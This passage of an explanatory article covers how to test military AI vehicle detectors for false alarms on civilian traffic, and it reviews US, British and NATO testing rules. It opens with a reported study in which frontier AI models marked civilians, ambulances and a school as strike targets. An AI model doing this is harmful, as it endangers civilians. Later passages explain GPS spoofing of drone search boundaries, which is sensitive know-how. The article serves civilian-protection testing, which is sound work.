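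Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the largest recent comparison to include civilians, tested 14 models from eight developers. In drone scenes, most of them computer-generated, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets. The study also tested the models on real satellite images of Minab, taken before the February 2026 strike on the school there. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that in the basic version of that test, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of 32 trials, while three OpenAI models never did.

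The Vals AI results show that a recent, capable model can mark a school as a target, and that models differ greatly. They are not false-alarm rates for a system in use, because Vals AI did not evaluate targeting accuracy. It is less clear why the models differ. From above, a school beside a military complex can look like part of it, and a model that left the school unmarked may have recognised it as a school or may have marked fewer buildings overall.

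Vision-language models could also affect detectors indirectly. Vals warns, according to EconoTimes, that people could use them to label large amounts of battlefield footage for training. That would make a 500,000-hour archive much easier to label, but if the model labelled civilian vans as military, a detector trained on those labels would learn the same mistake.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often a vision-language model mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones in overhead images. One possible reason is that attention has gone elsewhere. In *Testing the Limits*, Dorsey (2026) argues that AI companies' "red lines" concentrate on extreme cases, such as fully autonomous weapons, and divert attention from tools that help people select and identify targets. Results from colour photographs also may not carry over to night-time operations. Hofmeijer and colleagues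 warn that vision-language models learn mainly from colour images and may be poorly suited to thermal ones.

### The same truck on another day

A baker's van might deliver bread in the morning, carry soldiers to the front in the afternoon and evacuate a family the next day, and it would look the same from above on all three trips. Better data can help a model estimate how often such vans carry soldiers, but an overhead image still won't show what a particular van is carrying.

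Let x be the image and P(military | x) the share of vehicles with that appearance that are in military use. If a model has to answer "military" or "civilian" from the image alone, its lowest possible error rate on those vehicles is:

the smaller of P(military | x) and 1 − P(military | x)

Suppose 30 per cent of the vans on a road carry soldiers, and they look the same as the rest. A model that labels every van civilian has the lowest possible error rate, 30 per cent, but misses all the military ones. If it labels every van military, it finds them all, but 70 per cent of the targets it reports are civilian. A larger network or a million more images of the same kind can't help the model tell the vans apart.

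Video can supply some of the missing evidence. Calibre Defence thinks it would be very difficult for drones to target these vehicles without footage of soldiers in uniform getting in. Such footage would be a reason to treat the van as military, but the system would then have to track the van without confusing it with another, and detect when the soldiers got out. If the van disappeared under trees for ten minutes, the earlier video would no longer show who was inside. Article 52 of Protocol I refers to the circumstances at the time, so carrying soldiers yesterday doesn't by itself make the van a military objective today.

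## What should a test on recorded images contain?

A test on recorded images can show, before any flight, that a detector mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, but only if the images come from places that don't appear in the training images and most of them show civilian traffic. Developers usually collect one set of images, set part of it aside at random and measure accuracy on that part, which rarely meets either condition. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes reserving 10 to 30 per cent of the data as common practice.

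### How a random split hides the error

Drone video contains many nearly identical frames of the same vehicle. Suppose an archive has ten frames of each truck, and a developer moves a random fifth of all frames to the test set. For any test frame, the chance that the truck's other nine frames are all in the test set too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Almost every test image therefore shows a truck that also appears in the training images, on the same road and in the same light, so relying on background details such as the sand under the wheels raises the network's score.

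Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, measured how much a person detector's results can depend on how images are split between training and testing. They used a public set of thermal drone images that appears to come from 39 recordings, all of which supplied both training and test images. Their small detector found 32.7 per cent of the people on the published split, but only 12.3 per cent when they tested it on recordings kept entirely out of training. They call the comparison exploratory because they had chosen some of the detector's settings using images from those held-out recordings. In one version of a second dataset, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images.

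Shaya's radar experiment shows a larger gap. The network scored 96.8 per cent on new pictures from its training scenes, but 22.8 per cent in unfamiliar scenes.

A random split isn't always misleading. *Fields of The World* (2024), a dataset for mapping farm fields, compared test images that bordered training images with test images that did not, and found no significant difference in any country. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) cites Wadoux and colleagues' argument that holding out whole areas can make a map look worse than it is. It reports the score from a random split as an upper bound and the score from held-out areas as a lower bound.

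That argument is reasonable for a detector that will be used where its developers sampled the traffic. An army moving to another country has no such sample, so the score from held-out places is more relevant. The random-split score is still worth reporting, because the gap between the two scores gives an idea of how much accuracy the detector would lose in a new country.

### Hold out theatres, seasons and sensors

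To test how a detector handles a change of theatre, developers can leave out one theatre at a time. With footage from Iraq, Somalia, Afghanistan and Ukraine, they would train four detectors, each on three of the countries, and test each on the country left out. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) calls this an established remedy for the problem of neighbouring images. It also examines a public dataset whose split balances seasons, weather and object classes but not locations, so a split that looks careful can still leave neighbouring images as the main problem.

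The four results measure how well the training method works in a new theatre. If the developers then train a final detector on footage from all four countries, they have no unfamiliar theatre left to test it on. They need to keep one country out of training permanently or collect footage from another theatre.

Testers should treat seasons and sensors the same way, first one at a time and then together. Otherwise a failure will be as hard to explain as the one in the Air Force's missile test. They should also record the camera angle and measure its effect separately, or they may blame a new country for errors that a steeper camera angle caused. In Shaya's tests on 40 types of civilian vehicle, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training pictures over more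 angles did not help.

Testers should also set the threshold before the test and not change it during the test. Venkat and Anjali set the threshold of a standard detector at one location, aiming for either 0.5 or 1 false alarm per image. At new locations, the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. Adjusting the threshold at each new location would have hidden this increase, which a user in the field would still have experienced.

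The Department of Defense's guidebook tells testers to verify that the training and test data are "statistically similar". Images from a theatre held out of training are meant to be different, so they fail that check. Similar test images can show whether the network has learned its task at all, but testers also need dissimilar ones. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) comes closer to what testers need to detect this error. It calls for an independent test set that shares no "instance" with the training data and includes examples unlike it. But if an instance means a single image, neighbouring frames of the same truck could still appear in both sets. A test plan should therefore divide footage by place and vehicle.

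### Film ordinary traffic

In a scene with no military vehicles, every alert is an error. Annotators only have to count the vehicles, so these scenes take little work to prepare. Suitable footage might show a motorway, a market or a harvest in a peaceful country with roads and vehicles similar to those in the war zone. In footage from the war zone itself, a few vehicles that look civilian may belong to fighters, so some alerts that seem wrong would be correct.

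These scenes can expose a fault that the guidebook calls "giraffing". A model reports giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training set had too many giraffes and too few pictures without them. A detector trained on footage full of gun trucks could likewise report gun trucks where there are none.

The right measure for scenes without military vehicles is the false-alarm rate. In these scenes, precision is zero whether the detector raises one false alarm or a thousand, and recall is undefined. The guidebook warns that both measures ignore true negatives, which here are the civilian vehicles that the detector correctly does not report. But a detector that never reported anything would have a perfect false-alarm rate, so testers also have to measure recall on military vehicles at the same threshold.

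Results on a standard dataset can poorly predict performance on such scenes. Venkat and Anjali describe Manzini and Murphy's test of a person detector that had 84 per cent recall and 79 per cent precision on mountain photographs. On 18,759 frames from a real wilderness search, the detector labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people, missed members of the search team and produced no useful lead.

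### Add look-alikes and roads outside the search area

Few civilian vehicles in ordinary traffic look like military ones, so testers have to add some that do: pickups loaded with pipe or water tanks, combine harvesters, mobile cranes, fuel lorries and ambulances. They can learn more by filming the same pickup with an empty bed, then with a load of pipe, then with a mock gun. If the road, light and camera stay the same, any change in the detector's output comes from the load.

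The test should run the whole system on footage of an aid convoy as well as on pictures of individual lorries. According to Just Security, aid workers often travel in organised convoys and armoured vehicles, work from secure compounds and keep in regular contact with armed groups. A detector that examines single frames may not respond to a convoy's spacing or route, but software that combines detections over time might.

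The test should include images from outside the search area, because most civilian vehicles are there and even a low false-alarm rate produces many errors among them. Testers should first switch the location filter off to count the detector's errors, then switch it on to count how many still get through. They should choose roads at random, with busier roads more likely to be chosen, because roads that a planner picks by hand may be unusually quiet.

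### Swap the background

A background swap can reveal whether a detector relies on a vehicle's surroundings. Testers cut a vehicle and its shadow out of one image and paste them into another, matching the scale and the direction of the light. The table gives invented results for 500 gun trucks and 500 farm pickups, each pasted onto two kinds of ground.

| Reported as military | On desert | On farmland |
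|---|---|---|
| Gun trucks | 95% | 70% |
| Farm pickups | 30% | 4% |

Both columns show the same vehicles, so the desert background alone raises the false-alarm rate from 4 to 30 per cent. A test using only farmland would not reveal this, and the detector might fail in dry, bare fields. Pasting can itself cause errors, so testers should also paste each vehicle onto another patch of its original kind of ground. If the results change there too, the editing is probably the cause.

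Shaya reports that when Geng and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of the MSTAR radar pictures, accuracy fell from the usual 99 per cent to between 50 and 60 per cent.

Developers can also train one extra network on backgrounds alone and another on vehicles alone. Shaya recommends publishing both scores because they can reveal differences between models that otherwise look equal. For example, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and one pretrained on about 180,000 radar images both scored 99.1 per cent on MSTAR. With the vehicle removed, the kind pretrained on radar images scored about six points higher. These checks require new training runs, but an outside tester who has only the finished detector can still swap backgrounds.

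### Report each vehicle type and place

A detector can have a low average error rate and still get nearly every vehicle in one group wrong. The table shows invented results for 3,000 civilian vehicles.

| Civilian vehicle | Tested | Reported as military | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and vans | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Buses and lorries | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Pickups with empty beds | 300 | 3 | 1% |
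| Loaded pickups | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| **All** | **3,000** | **30** | **1%** |

An overall rate of 1 per cent suggests 100 false alarms among 10,000 vehicles. But the number depends on the local traffic:

expected false alarms = Σ (vehicles of each type in the district) × (false-alarm rate for that type)

Suppose a farming district has 5,000 cars and vans, 1,500 buses and lorries, 1,500 empty pickups and 2,000 loaded ones. The detector would raise about 470 false alarms there, 440 of them on loaded pickups. The same formula avoids overestimating the number of errors in a city with few look-alikes when the test contains many.

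A test also needs separate results for each place. Alblas and colleagues tested a general-purpose vision model on military vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine. Its accuracy averaged 71 per cent, but was 81 per cent on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. *Better, Not Just More* (2023), a review of machine learning for satellite imagery, warns that overall scores hide such variation and suggests grouping results by region.

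Testers may not think of every group that matters, so Alblas and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically. Their method turns each image into a list of numbers and subtracts the average for that class of vehicle, which leaves mostly information about the surroundings. It then groups similar images, and a vision-language model describes each group. In photographs of dogs, the method picked out images that the researchers had deliberately degraded, for example with artificial snow. It also grouped military vehicles by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped. The researchers don't consider the method ready to replace human inspection, but it could still help a tester notice that many errors come from, say, muddy farmyards.

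### How many vehicles are enough?

If a detector's true false-alarm rate is r, its chance of making no mistakes on n independent civilian vehicles is (1 − r)ⁿ. The rule of three approximates the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, which is the rate at which a perfect result would still occur 5 per cent of the time:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 civilian vehicles, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 0.1 per cent. That still allows about 10 false alarms on a road network with 10,000 civilian vehicles. To lower the limit to one, the detector would have to raise no false alarms on about 30,000 test vehicles.

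A test that allows no mistakes can also reject good detectors. A detector with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, would make at least one mistake among 3,000 vehicles 78 per cent of the time, so it would pass only 22 per cent of the time. A test on 10,500 vehicles that allows up to five mistakes supports the same 0.1 per cent limit, and the same detector would pass it 57 per cent of the time.

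The test needs enough vehicles in each subgroup. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule of three separately to groups such as age bands. If only 60 of the 3,000 vehicles are ambulances, making no errors on them supports only the claim that the error rate for ambulances is below about 5 per cent.

### Why 3,000 frames are not 3,000 vehicles

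These calculations assume that each result is independent. If a detector mistakes a truck for a technical in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next, so the second frame adds little evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The effective number of independent frames is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per vehicle, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same vehicle. Suppose a test has 3,000 frames, 100 of each of 30 trucks, and ρ is 0.9. The effective number is about 33, so even a test with no errors supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 9 per cent.

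If ρ, the correlation between results on frames of the same truck, is 1, each truck counts as one observation, however many frames show it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains this for groups of related questions. Testers can't estimate ρ from a perfect result, because every frame has the same outcome, so the safe choice is to count trucks rather than frames.

Results for different trucks can also be correlated, because vehicles filmed on one flight share the same weather, road and camera angle. Even a correlation of 0.01 matters when many vehicles come from each flight. At that correlation, 3,000 vehicles from 10 flights provide about as much information as 750 independent ones, so a test with no false alarms can't rule out a rate of about 40 per 10,000 vehicles. If the same 3,000 vehicles came from 100 flights, that figure would fall to about 13. Adding flights is therefore often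 more useful than making them longer. Venkat and Anjali accounted for this correlation by calculating their margins of error from whole locations, one of which contained 1,312 of the 3,091 people in their test.

Counting errors per frame can also make a detector look safer than it is. Ten seconds of video contain about 300 frames. If a detector had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of reporting a civilian truck as a target in each frame, it would do so at least once in 26 per cent of such videos. Real errors tend to repeat on the same trucks, so the figure would usually be lower. But one alert may be enough to put a truck on a target list, so the test should count a truck as a false alarm if the system reports it as a target at any point in the video.

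### Vehicles with protected emblems

Just Security proposes that the Pentagon's director of operational testing fail targeting software that recommends a strike when a protected emblem (the red cross, red crescent or red crystal) is present. It also proposes that regional commanders certify, before a system is used, that testers have checked it against local aid groups and civilian conditions.

A good version of this test would include each ambulance twice, once with its emblem visible and once with it covered. A detector that reports neither as a target passes, and also protects unmarked ambulances. If it reports only the covered one, it spares ambulances only when the emblem is visible, and mud, darkness or the viewing angle can hide the emblem. A one-metre cross on a roof is ten pixels wide when each pixel covers 10 centimetres, but only about three pixels wide in the sharpest commercial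 satellite images. The test should also include aid groups' own logos, because many relief vehicles carry those instead of a protected emblem.

Fighters could exploit the rule by painting a red cross on a gun truck. CNA acknowledges that someone may misuse a symbol, or that a marked site may have lost its protection, and suggests software that alerts the operator to the symbol. Just Security replies that the enemy's crime does not cancel the duty to protect civilians. The two proposals can work together if the software never nominates a marked vehicle but a person with other evidence still can. Some disguised gun trucks would escape for a time, which seems acceptable to avoid attacking ambulances.

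### An example of pass marks

The pass marks below are an invented example and do not come from any official standard. They apply at the threshold the army intends to use, on images from a theatre not represented in the training data.

| Part of the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Ordinary civilian traffic | False-alarm rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, after allowing for vehicles filmed together |
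| Each look-alike type and each place | Below 1% at 95% confidence, which takes at least 300 independent vehicles |
| Background swaps | Below 1% for civilian vehicles on every background |
| Vehicles with protected emblems | No nominations among at least 300 vehicles |
| Military vehicles | Recall of at least 70% |

A detector must pass every part, so a good result on cars can't make up for a bad one on loaded pickups. The recall requirement keeps developers from passing the test with a detector that reports almost nothing. If the camera's images aren't sharp enough to show whether an object is a gun or a pipe, no detector that relies on the image alone could pass both the look-alike and recall parts for technicals. The army would then need a sharper camera or another source of evidence, or it would have to stop using the software to look for technicals.

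Official guidance is less specific. The Department of Defense's manual requires test plans to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but sets no maximum false-alarm rate. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the system will be used, which supports testing on theatres left out of the training data. The guidebook recommends checking whether performance "degrade[s] gracefully" or fails suddenly at the edge of the approved conditions. Neither document's advice on test data explicitly calls for civilian-only scenes or background swaps. According to War on the Rocks, a Pentagon board can now waive testing requirements that do not come from statute, so a programme might not have to meet even the existing requirements.

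Letting each programme set its own pass marks has some justification, because a system that searches an empty desert for missile launchers can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate than one that searches farmland for pickups. But each programme should set them before testing. Otherwise, a developer who finds a 3 per cent false-alarm rate on ambulances can decide that this is acceptable.

### Objections

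Most of this test needs civilian images, so it matters less that military ones are scarce and often secret. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) introduced two sets of aerial images from New Zealand and Utah, with the vehicles labelled. Nearly every vehicle in them is presumably civilian, so almost any military label would be wrong. The images may not match the view from a military drone, but they could provide an easy first check.

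Image generators can fill some of the remaining gaps. Fokkinga and colleagues used one to generate images of military vehicles in city streets, desert, forest, mud and snow. The guidebook warns that synthetic images are useful for training only if they share the relevant patterns with real ones, and the same is true for testing. A false alarm on a generated farm truck is a good reason to film a real one, but a correct result is much weaker evidence of how the system will treat real trucks.

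The objection that nobody has images of the next war is harder to answer. Suppose an army tests a detector on k theatres held out of its training data, and the next theatre is no more unusual than those. The chance that the detector does worse there than in any of the k theatres is 1/(k + 1). That is 20 per cent with four theatres, and an army would need 19 to lower it to 5 per cent. A new war may also be more unusual than the old ones. Testing on past theatres can therefore expose a detector that depends on one landscape, but can't guarantee that a detector that passes will work in the next war. Once an army knows where it is going, it should add recordings of local traffic to the test.

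Repeated attempts may also let a developer pass the test without a better detector. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 vehicles. If a developer submitted 20 such detectors, each tested on different vehicles, at least one would have a 64 per cent chance of passing. Repeated attempts on the same images are worse, since the developer can use each result to adjust the next version. The Department of Defense's manual addresses part of this problem by keeping the independent test set from developers and expanding it over time. Testers should also report the number of attempts and use new images for each one.

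Some training aimed at passing the test is useful. If a developer expects loaded pickups in the test and trains on thousands of them from many countries, the detector will probably raise fewer false alarms on real farmers' pickups. Such training becomes a problem when the developer knows which particular pickups are in the test.

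## What must be tested in the field, and do present rules require it?

An army needs field trials to learn whether a system will stay within its search area in flight, how hurried reviewers will treat its alerts, and how the system will handle traffic that nobody has filmed yet. Recorded images can't show these things. American, British and NATO rules call for realistic testing in general terms, but none appears to require a test on civilian vehicles.

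### Whether the boundary holds in flight

Testers can check a search boundary by parking vehicles at surveyed points on both sides of it, fitting each with a satellite tracker, and flying the drone over them. Some of the vehicles should be military, because otherwise a system that reports nothing near the boundary would appear to make no errors. After each flight, they compare the trackers' positions with those the drone recorded. They count every vehicle outside the boundary that the system stored, passed to another drone, showed to an operator or proposed for attack.

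Suppose the errors in a vehicle's estimated position follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ metres, plus a steady offset of b metres towards the search area. The chance that the location filter places a vehicle d metres outside the line on the inside is:

Φ((b − d) ÷ σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. The table uses a σ of 20 metres and compares a normal flight with one in which false satellite signals shift every position by 60 metres.

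| Vehicle's distance outside the boundary | Normal flight | 60-metre shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 31% | 99% |
| 50 metres | 0.6% | 69% |
| 100 metres | Almost 0% | 2% |

Moving the boundary 50 metres inwards would cut the chance of the filter letting the nearest vehicle through from 31 per cent to 0.1 per cent in normal flight. With the shifted positions, the filter would still let that vehicle through half the time. The new margin would therefore pass a test in normal flight but fail under attack.

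Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would require an independent team to test autonomous weapons under jamming, spoofing and disrupted communications. Jamming blocks a signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Spoofing is more dangerous for a search boundary because a drone can hold its fire when it loses its position, but a false position gives it no obvious cue to do so.

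### How reviewers decide

A trial with operators should use the analysts who will work with the system, on their usual screens and with as little time as they would have in a war. Testers mix recordings with known answers into the analysts' work, including civilian vehicles that the detector has wrongly flagged, and count how many of those vehicles the analysts accept as targets. A second group judges the same recordings without the detector's boxes. Comparing the groups shows whether the software improves the analysts' decisions, which the Maven team found hard to judge without a baseline for human performance.

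The recordings need roughly the same mix of real targets and false alarms that analysts would see in use. If half the alerts in a trial are wrong, analysts will soon become suspicious of all of them. They may check alerts much less carefully in a theatre where the detector has been right 19 times out of 20.

Small trials will miss important differences. Suppose analysts accept 8 per cent of false alarms when they see the detector's label first, and 4 per cent when they have to classify the vehicle before seeing it. The number of false alarms each group must judge for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference is:

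n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ at 0.08 and p₂ at 0.04, n is about 550 per group, or 20 analysts who each see 28 false alarms. But some analysts are more trusting than others, so each analyst's answers are likely to be correlated. If that correlation is 0.05, each group needs about 46 analysts.

The same trial can vary how long analysts have to review each alert. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that the bills US senators introduced in May and June don't settle how much time, information and independence an operator needs. Testers could give some analysts 20 seconds per alert, others a minute and others five minutes. If analysts accept fewer false alarms with a minute than with 20 seconds, but no fewer with five minutes, commanders would have a reason to limit the number of alerts each analyst receives so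 that each alert gets a minute. If extra time doesn't reduce the number of false alarms accepted, the analysts probably need a different source of evidence.

### A silent trial in the operating theatre

In a silent trial, the detector runs on live video from the area of operations, but nobody who chooses targets sees its output. For each detection, the system logs the image, position, class, confidence score and model version, and whether the location filter would have removed it. A separate team checks the log afterwards. Hospitals test diagnostic software in a similar way before letting it influence treatment.

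Such a trial exposes the detector to whatever is on the roads that month. Families may pile mattresses onto pickups to flee, aid groups may hire local lorries, and drivers may stop or turn off the road when they hear a drone. Local experience matters even for well-funded civilian systems. Steckler notes that the driverless-car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars will operate, and still relies on remote staff to help with difficult situations.

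The checkers should record their own judgement of each vehicle before they see the detector's label. They also need evidence that the detector lacked, such as an hour of later video or a report from a checkpoint. When they still can't tell who was driving, they should say so instead of guessing. If they find that 120 of 400 alerts were for military vehicles and 200 for civilian ones, and can't decide about the other 80, the detector's precision was between 30 and 50 per cent.

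To measure the false-alarm rate as well as precision, the team has to check a random sample of the vehicles the detector did not report. Checking that sample also reveals military vehicles the detector missed.

A useful trial can be short. Suppose a drone makes two flights a day for two weeks and films 150 different vehicles per flight, 4,200 in all. If the detector's results for vehicles from the same flight have a correlation of 0.01, the 4,200 vehicles provide about as much information as 1,690 independent ones. Nearly all would be civilian, and if the detector raised no false alarms on those, its false-alarm rate would probably be below about 0.2 per cent. This upper limit would be higher if the same local vehicles appeared day after day.

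During a silent trial, the detector may find a gun truck heading for a patrol that no one warns. An officer outside the targeting team could watch for alerts near friendly troops and warn the troops without proposing the vehicle as a target. At the start of a war, an army may be unable to run a silent trial because it has no aircraft over the area, and that problem has no equally simple solution.

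### Sampling, triggers and updates

A detector that passes a test in June may fail in December, when snow covers the roads or refugees fill them. Independent checkers should therefore review a random sample of alerts every week, including alerts that operators accepted. If they review only rejected alerts, they will miss the mistakes the operators failed to catch.

Suppose 80 per cent of alerts are normally correct, and the army stops using the detector whenever fewer than 150 of the 200 alerts sampled in a week are correct. Chance alone would cause this in about 3.5 per cent of weeks, or roughly twice a year. If precision fell to 70 per cent, the army would have a 93 per cent chance of stopping in the first week. Precision can also fall because enemy vehicles have left the district, but the army still has a reason to stop, since a larger share of the alerts are then civilian vehicles.

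The mix of detections can give an earlier warning, because nobody has to check the images first. One measure, which banks use to see whether their loan applicants have changed, is the population stability index:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If technicals rise from 30 to 50 per cent of detections, while military trucks fall from 50 to 40 per cent and tanks from 20 to 10, the index is 0.19. Banks commonly investigate values above 0.1 and treat values above 0.25 as serious, though those limits have no special validity for vehicles. The rise could mean that fighters have brought up more gun trucks or that the harvest has started. The index would be the same in either case, so a high value should lead to more checking.

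An army could agree on its responses before it starts using the system. These are invented examples:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 150 of 200 sampled alerts are correct | Stop nominations and retest on local traffic |
| The mix of detections changes sharply | Check another 200 alerts within a day |
| A nominated vehicle proves to have been civilian after an attack | Stop nominating that class until investigators find the cause |
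| New model version, threshold or camera | Repeat the recorded-image test, then compare old and new on live video |
| New district or season | Run another silent trial |

The responses should take effect automatically, and overriding them should require a senior officer's written decision, because warnings are easy to pass over in a fast campaign. Just Security notes that, according to the most recent reporting, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab.

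Every update needs a new test because it can make a system worse. Steckler reports that when developers trained self-driving vehicles on crash data, the vehicles learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often.

Developers who update a model every week can't wait two weeks for each silent trial. They can instead run the old and new versions on the same live video and have people check only the vehicles the two classify differently. If the versions agree on 9,880 of 10,000 vehicles, people need to check only the other 120 to find out which version makes fewer mistakes. This comparison misses mistakes that both versions make, so it can replace a full trial only for small updates in a theatre where the old version has already passed.

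All of this depends on access to the logs. In a Brennan Center for Justice report, *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor systems owned by private companies. A contract could settle this before the first flight by giving the military's testers access to every detection, score and model version.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

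The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American rule. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. It requires realistic testing of weapons. After a later change, testers must repeat earlier tests to see whether anything has got worse (a regression test) and confirm that critical safety features still work.

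The directive sets no maximum false-alarm rate and doesn't single out civilian vehicles. It is unclear whether accuracy on farm pickups counts as a critical safety feature. A developer could argue that the phrase covers the means of aborting an attack but not the classification of vehicles. According to Just Security, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers, and there is no clear standard for measuring whether they do.

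Some autonomous weapons must pass an additional review by senior officials before development and again before deployment. The directive exempts some kinds of system from this review, according to a summary from DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme.

Software that only suggests targets is harder to classify. A drone that finds vehicles and suggests them to its operator as targets can fall under the directive as a semi-autonomous weapon, but a platform such as Maven Smart System is not itself a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data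 and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That makes sense for the error that old training data can cause, because the farmer is in the same danger whether the wrong label comes from a drone or a distant server.

According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to use the update to tighten its definitions, because people use "autonomous weapons" for very different systems.

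The June memorandum also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains. Toh and Ayoub had warned in March that the Trump administration might weaken the Biden-era rules on AI risk, which they already considered inadequate.

### Other American, British and NATO rules

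The Pentagon's testing guidance for AI comes closer to addressing the problem than the directive does, because it favours test data that match the place where the system will be used. Its advice to keep expanding the test set also implies that tests should be repeated.

Last year's defence law requires the Pentagon to form a team to set performance standards and testing procedures for AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. That team could require tests on civilian vehicles, but the law leaves the content of the standards to the Pentagon. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the Pentagon must also tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, why, and for how long.

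Britain's Ministry of Defence published principles for military AI in 2022 that call for regular testing of a system's reliability, particularly as it learns or enters a new context. This covers both an updated model and a new theatre, at least in general terms. Teams must also reduce the risk of unintended bias and harm when they redeploy a system. The principles let each team decide whether to include farm vehicles in its reliability tests.

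Under NATO's 2021 principles, each AI application should have a well-defined use, and testing should cover its safety and robustness within that use throughout its life. The scope of testing therefore depends on how narrowly the army defines the use. If the use is "finding armoured vehicles in desert terrain", the army would have to test the detector on farmland before using it there, whereas "finding military vehicles" would allow it anywhere.

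Legal reviews are a separate safeguard. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe tests, but a lawyer can hardly judge whether a weapon can distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones without knowing how often it confuses them. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous weapon.

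| Rule | Tests on civilian vehicles | Tests in a new theatre | Tests of an updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not specified | Realistic conditions, but no set test for each theatre | Yes, of critical safety features |
| US testing guidance for AI | Not specified | Recommends test data that match the place of use | Implied |
| British principles | Not specified | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
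| NATO principles | Not specified | Only if the defined use excludes the new theatre | Yes, in general terms |
| Article 36 review | Not specified | Not specified | Only if the update counts as a new weapon |

An army could comply with every rule in the table without ever measuring how often its detector mistakes civilian vehicles for targets. But a conscientious tester could cite almost any of those rules to justify measuring this, since a realistic test of a vehicle detector should include civilian vehicles.

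### What Congress has proposed

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closer than any other bill to filling the gap. It would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or attack targets. A commander would have to review any significant expansion of the area where a system may attack. The Pentagon would have to monitor each system for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. According to Just Security, the bill also requires tests with a realistic civilian presence.

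Its definition of an "unintended engagement" as damage to people or objects that operators did not intend to target could cause trouble. If an operator approves an attack on a farmer's pickup because the screen labels it a "technical", the operator did, in one sense, intend to hit that pickup. A lawyer could reply that the operator intended to hit an armed vehicle and hit a civilian one. Adding the words "or mistakenly believed to be lawful targets" to the definition would remove the doubt.

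The Senate's defence bill borrows more from a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their text, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), would require systems to finish attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and to stop or ask an operator if they cannot. It would also require a weapon's design and planned use to account for "risks to nontargets". A programme could claim to have accounted for farmers, who are nontargets, without filming any.

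Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's text also specifies testing criteria and requires records of target selection. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the text would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law, including a duty to share details of safety testing with Congress. None of this was law on 8 December 2026, the date of the text prepared for a final vote, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

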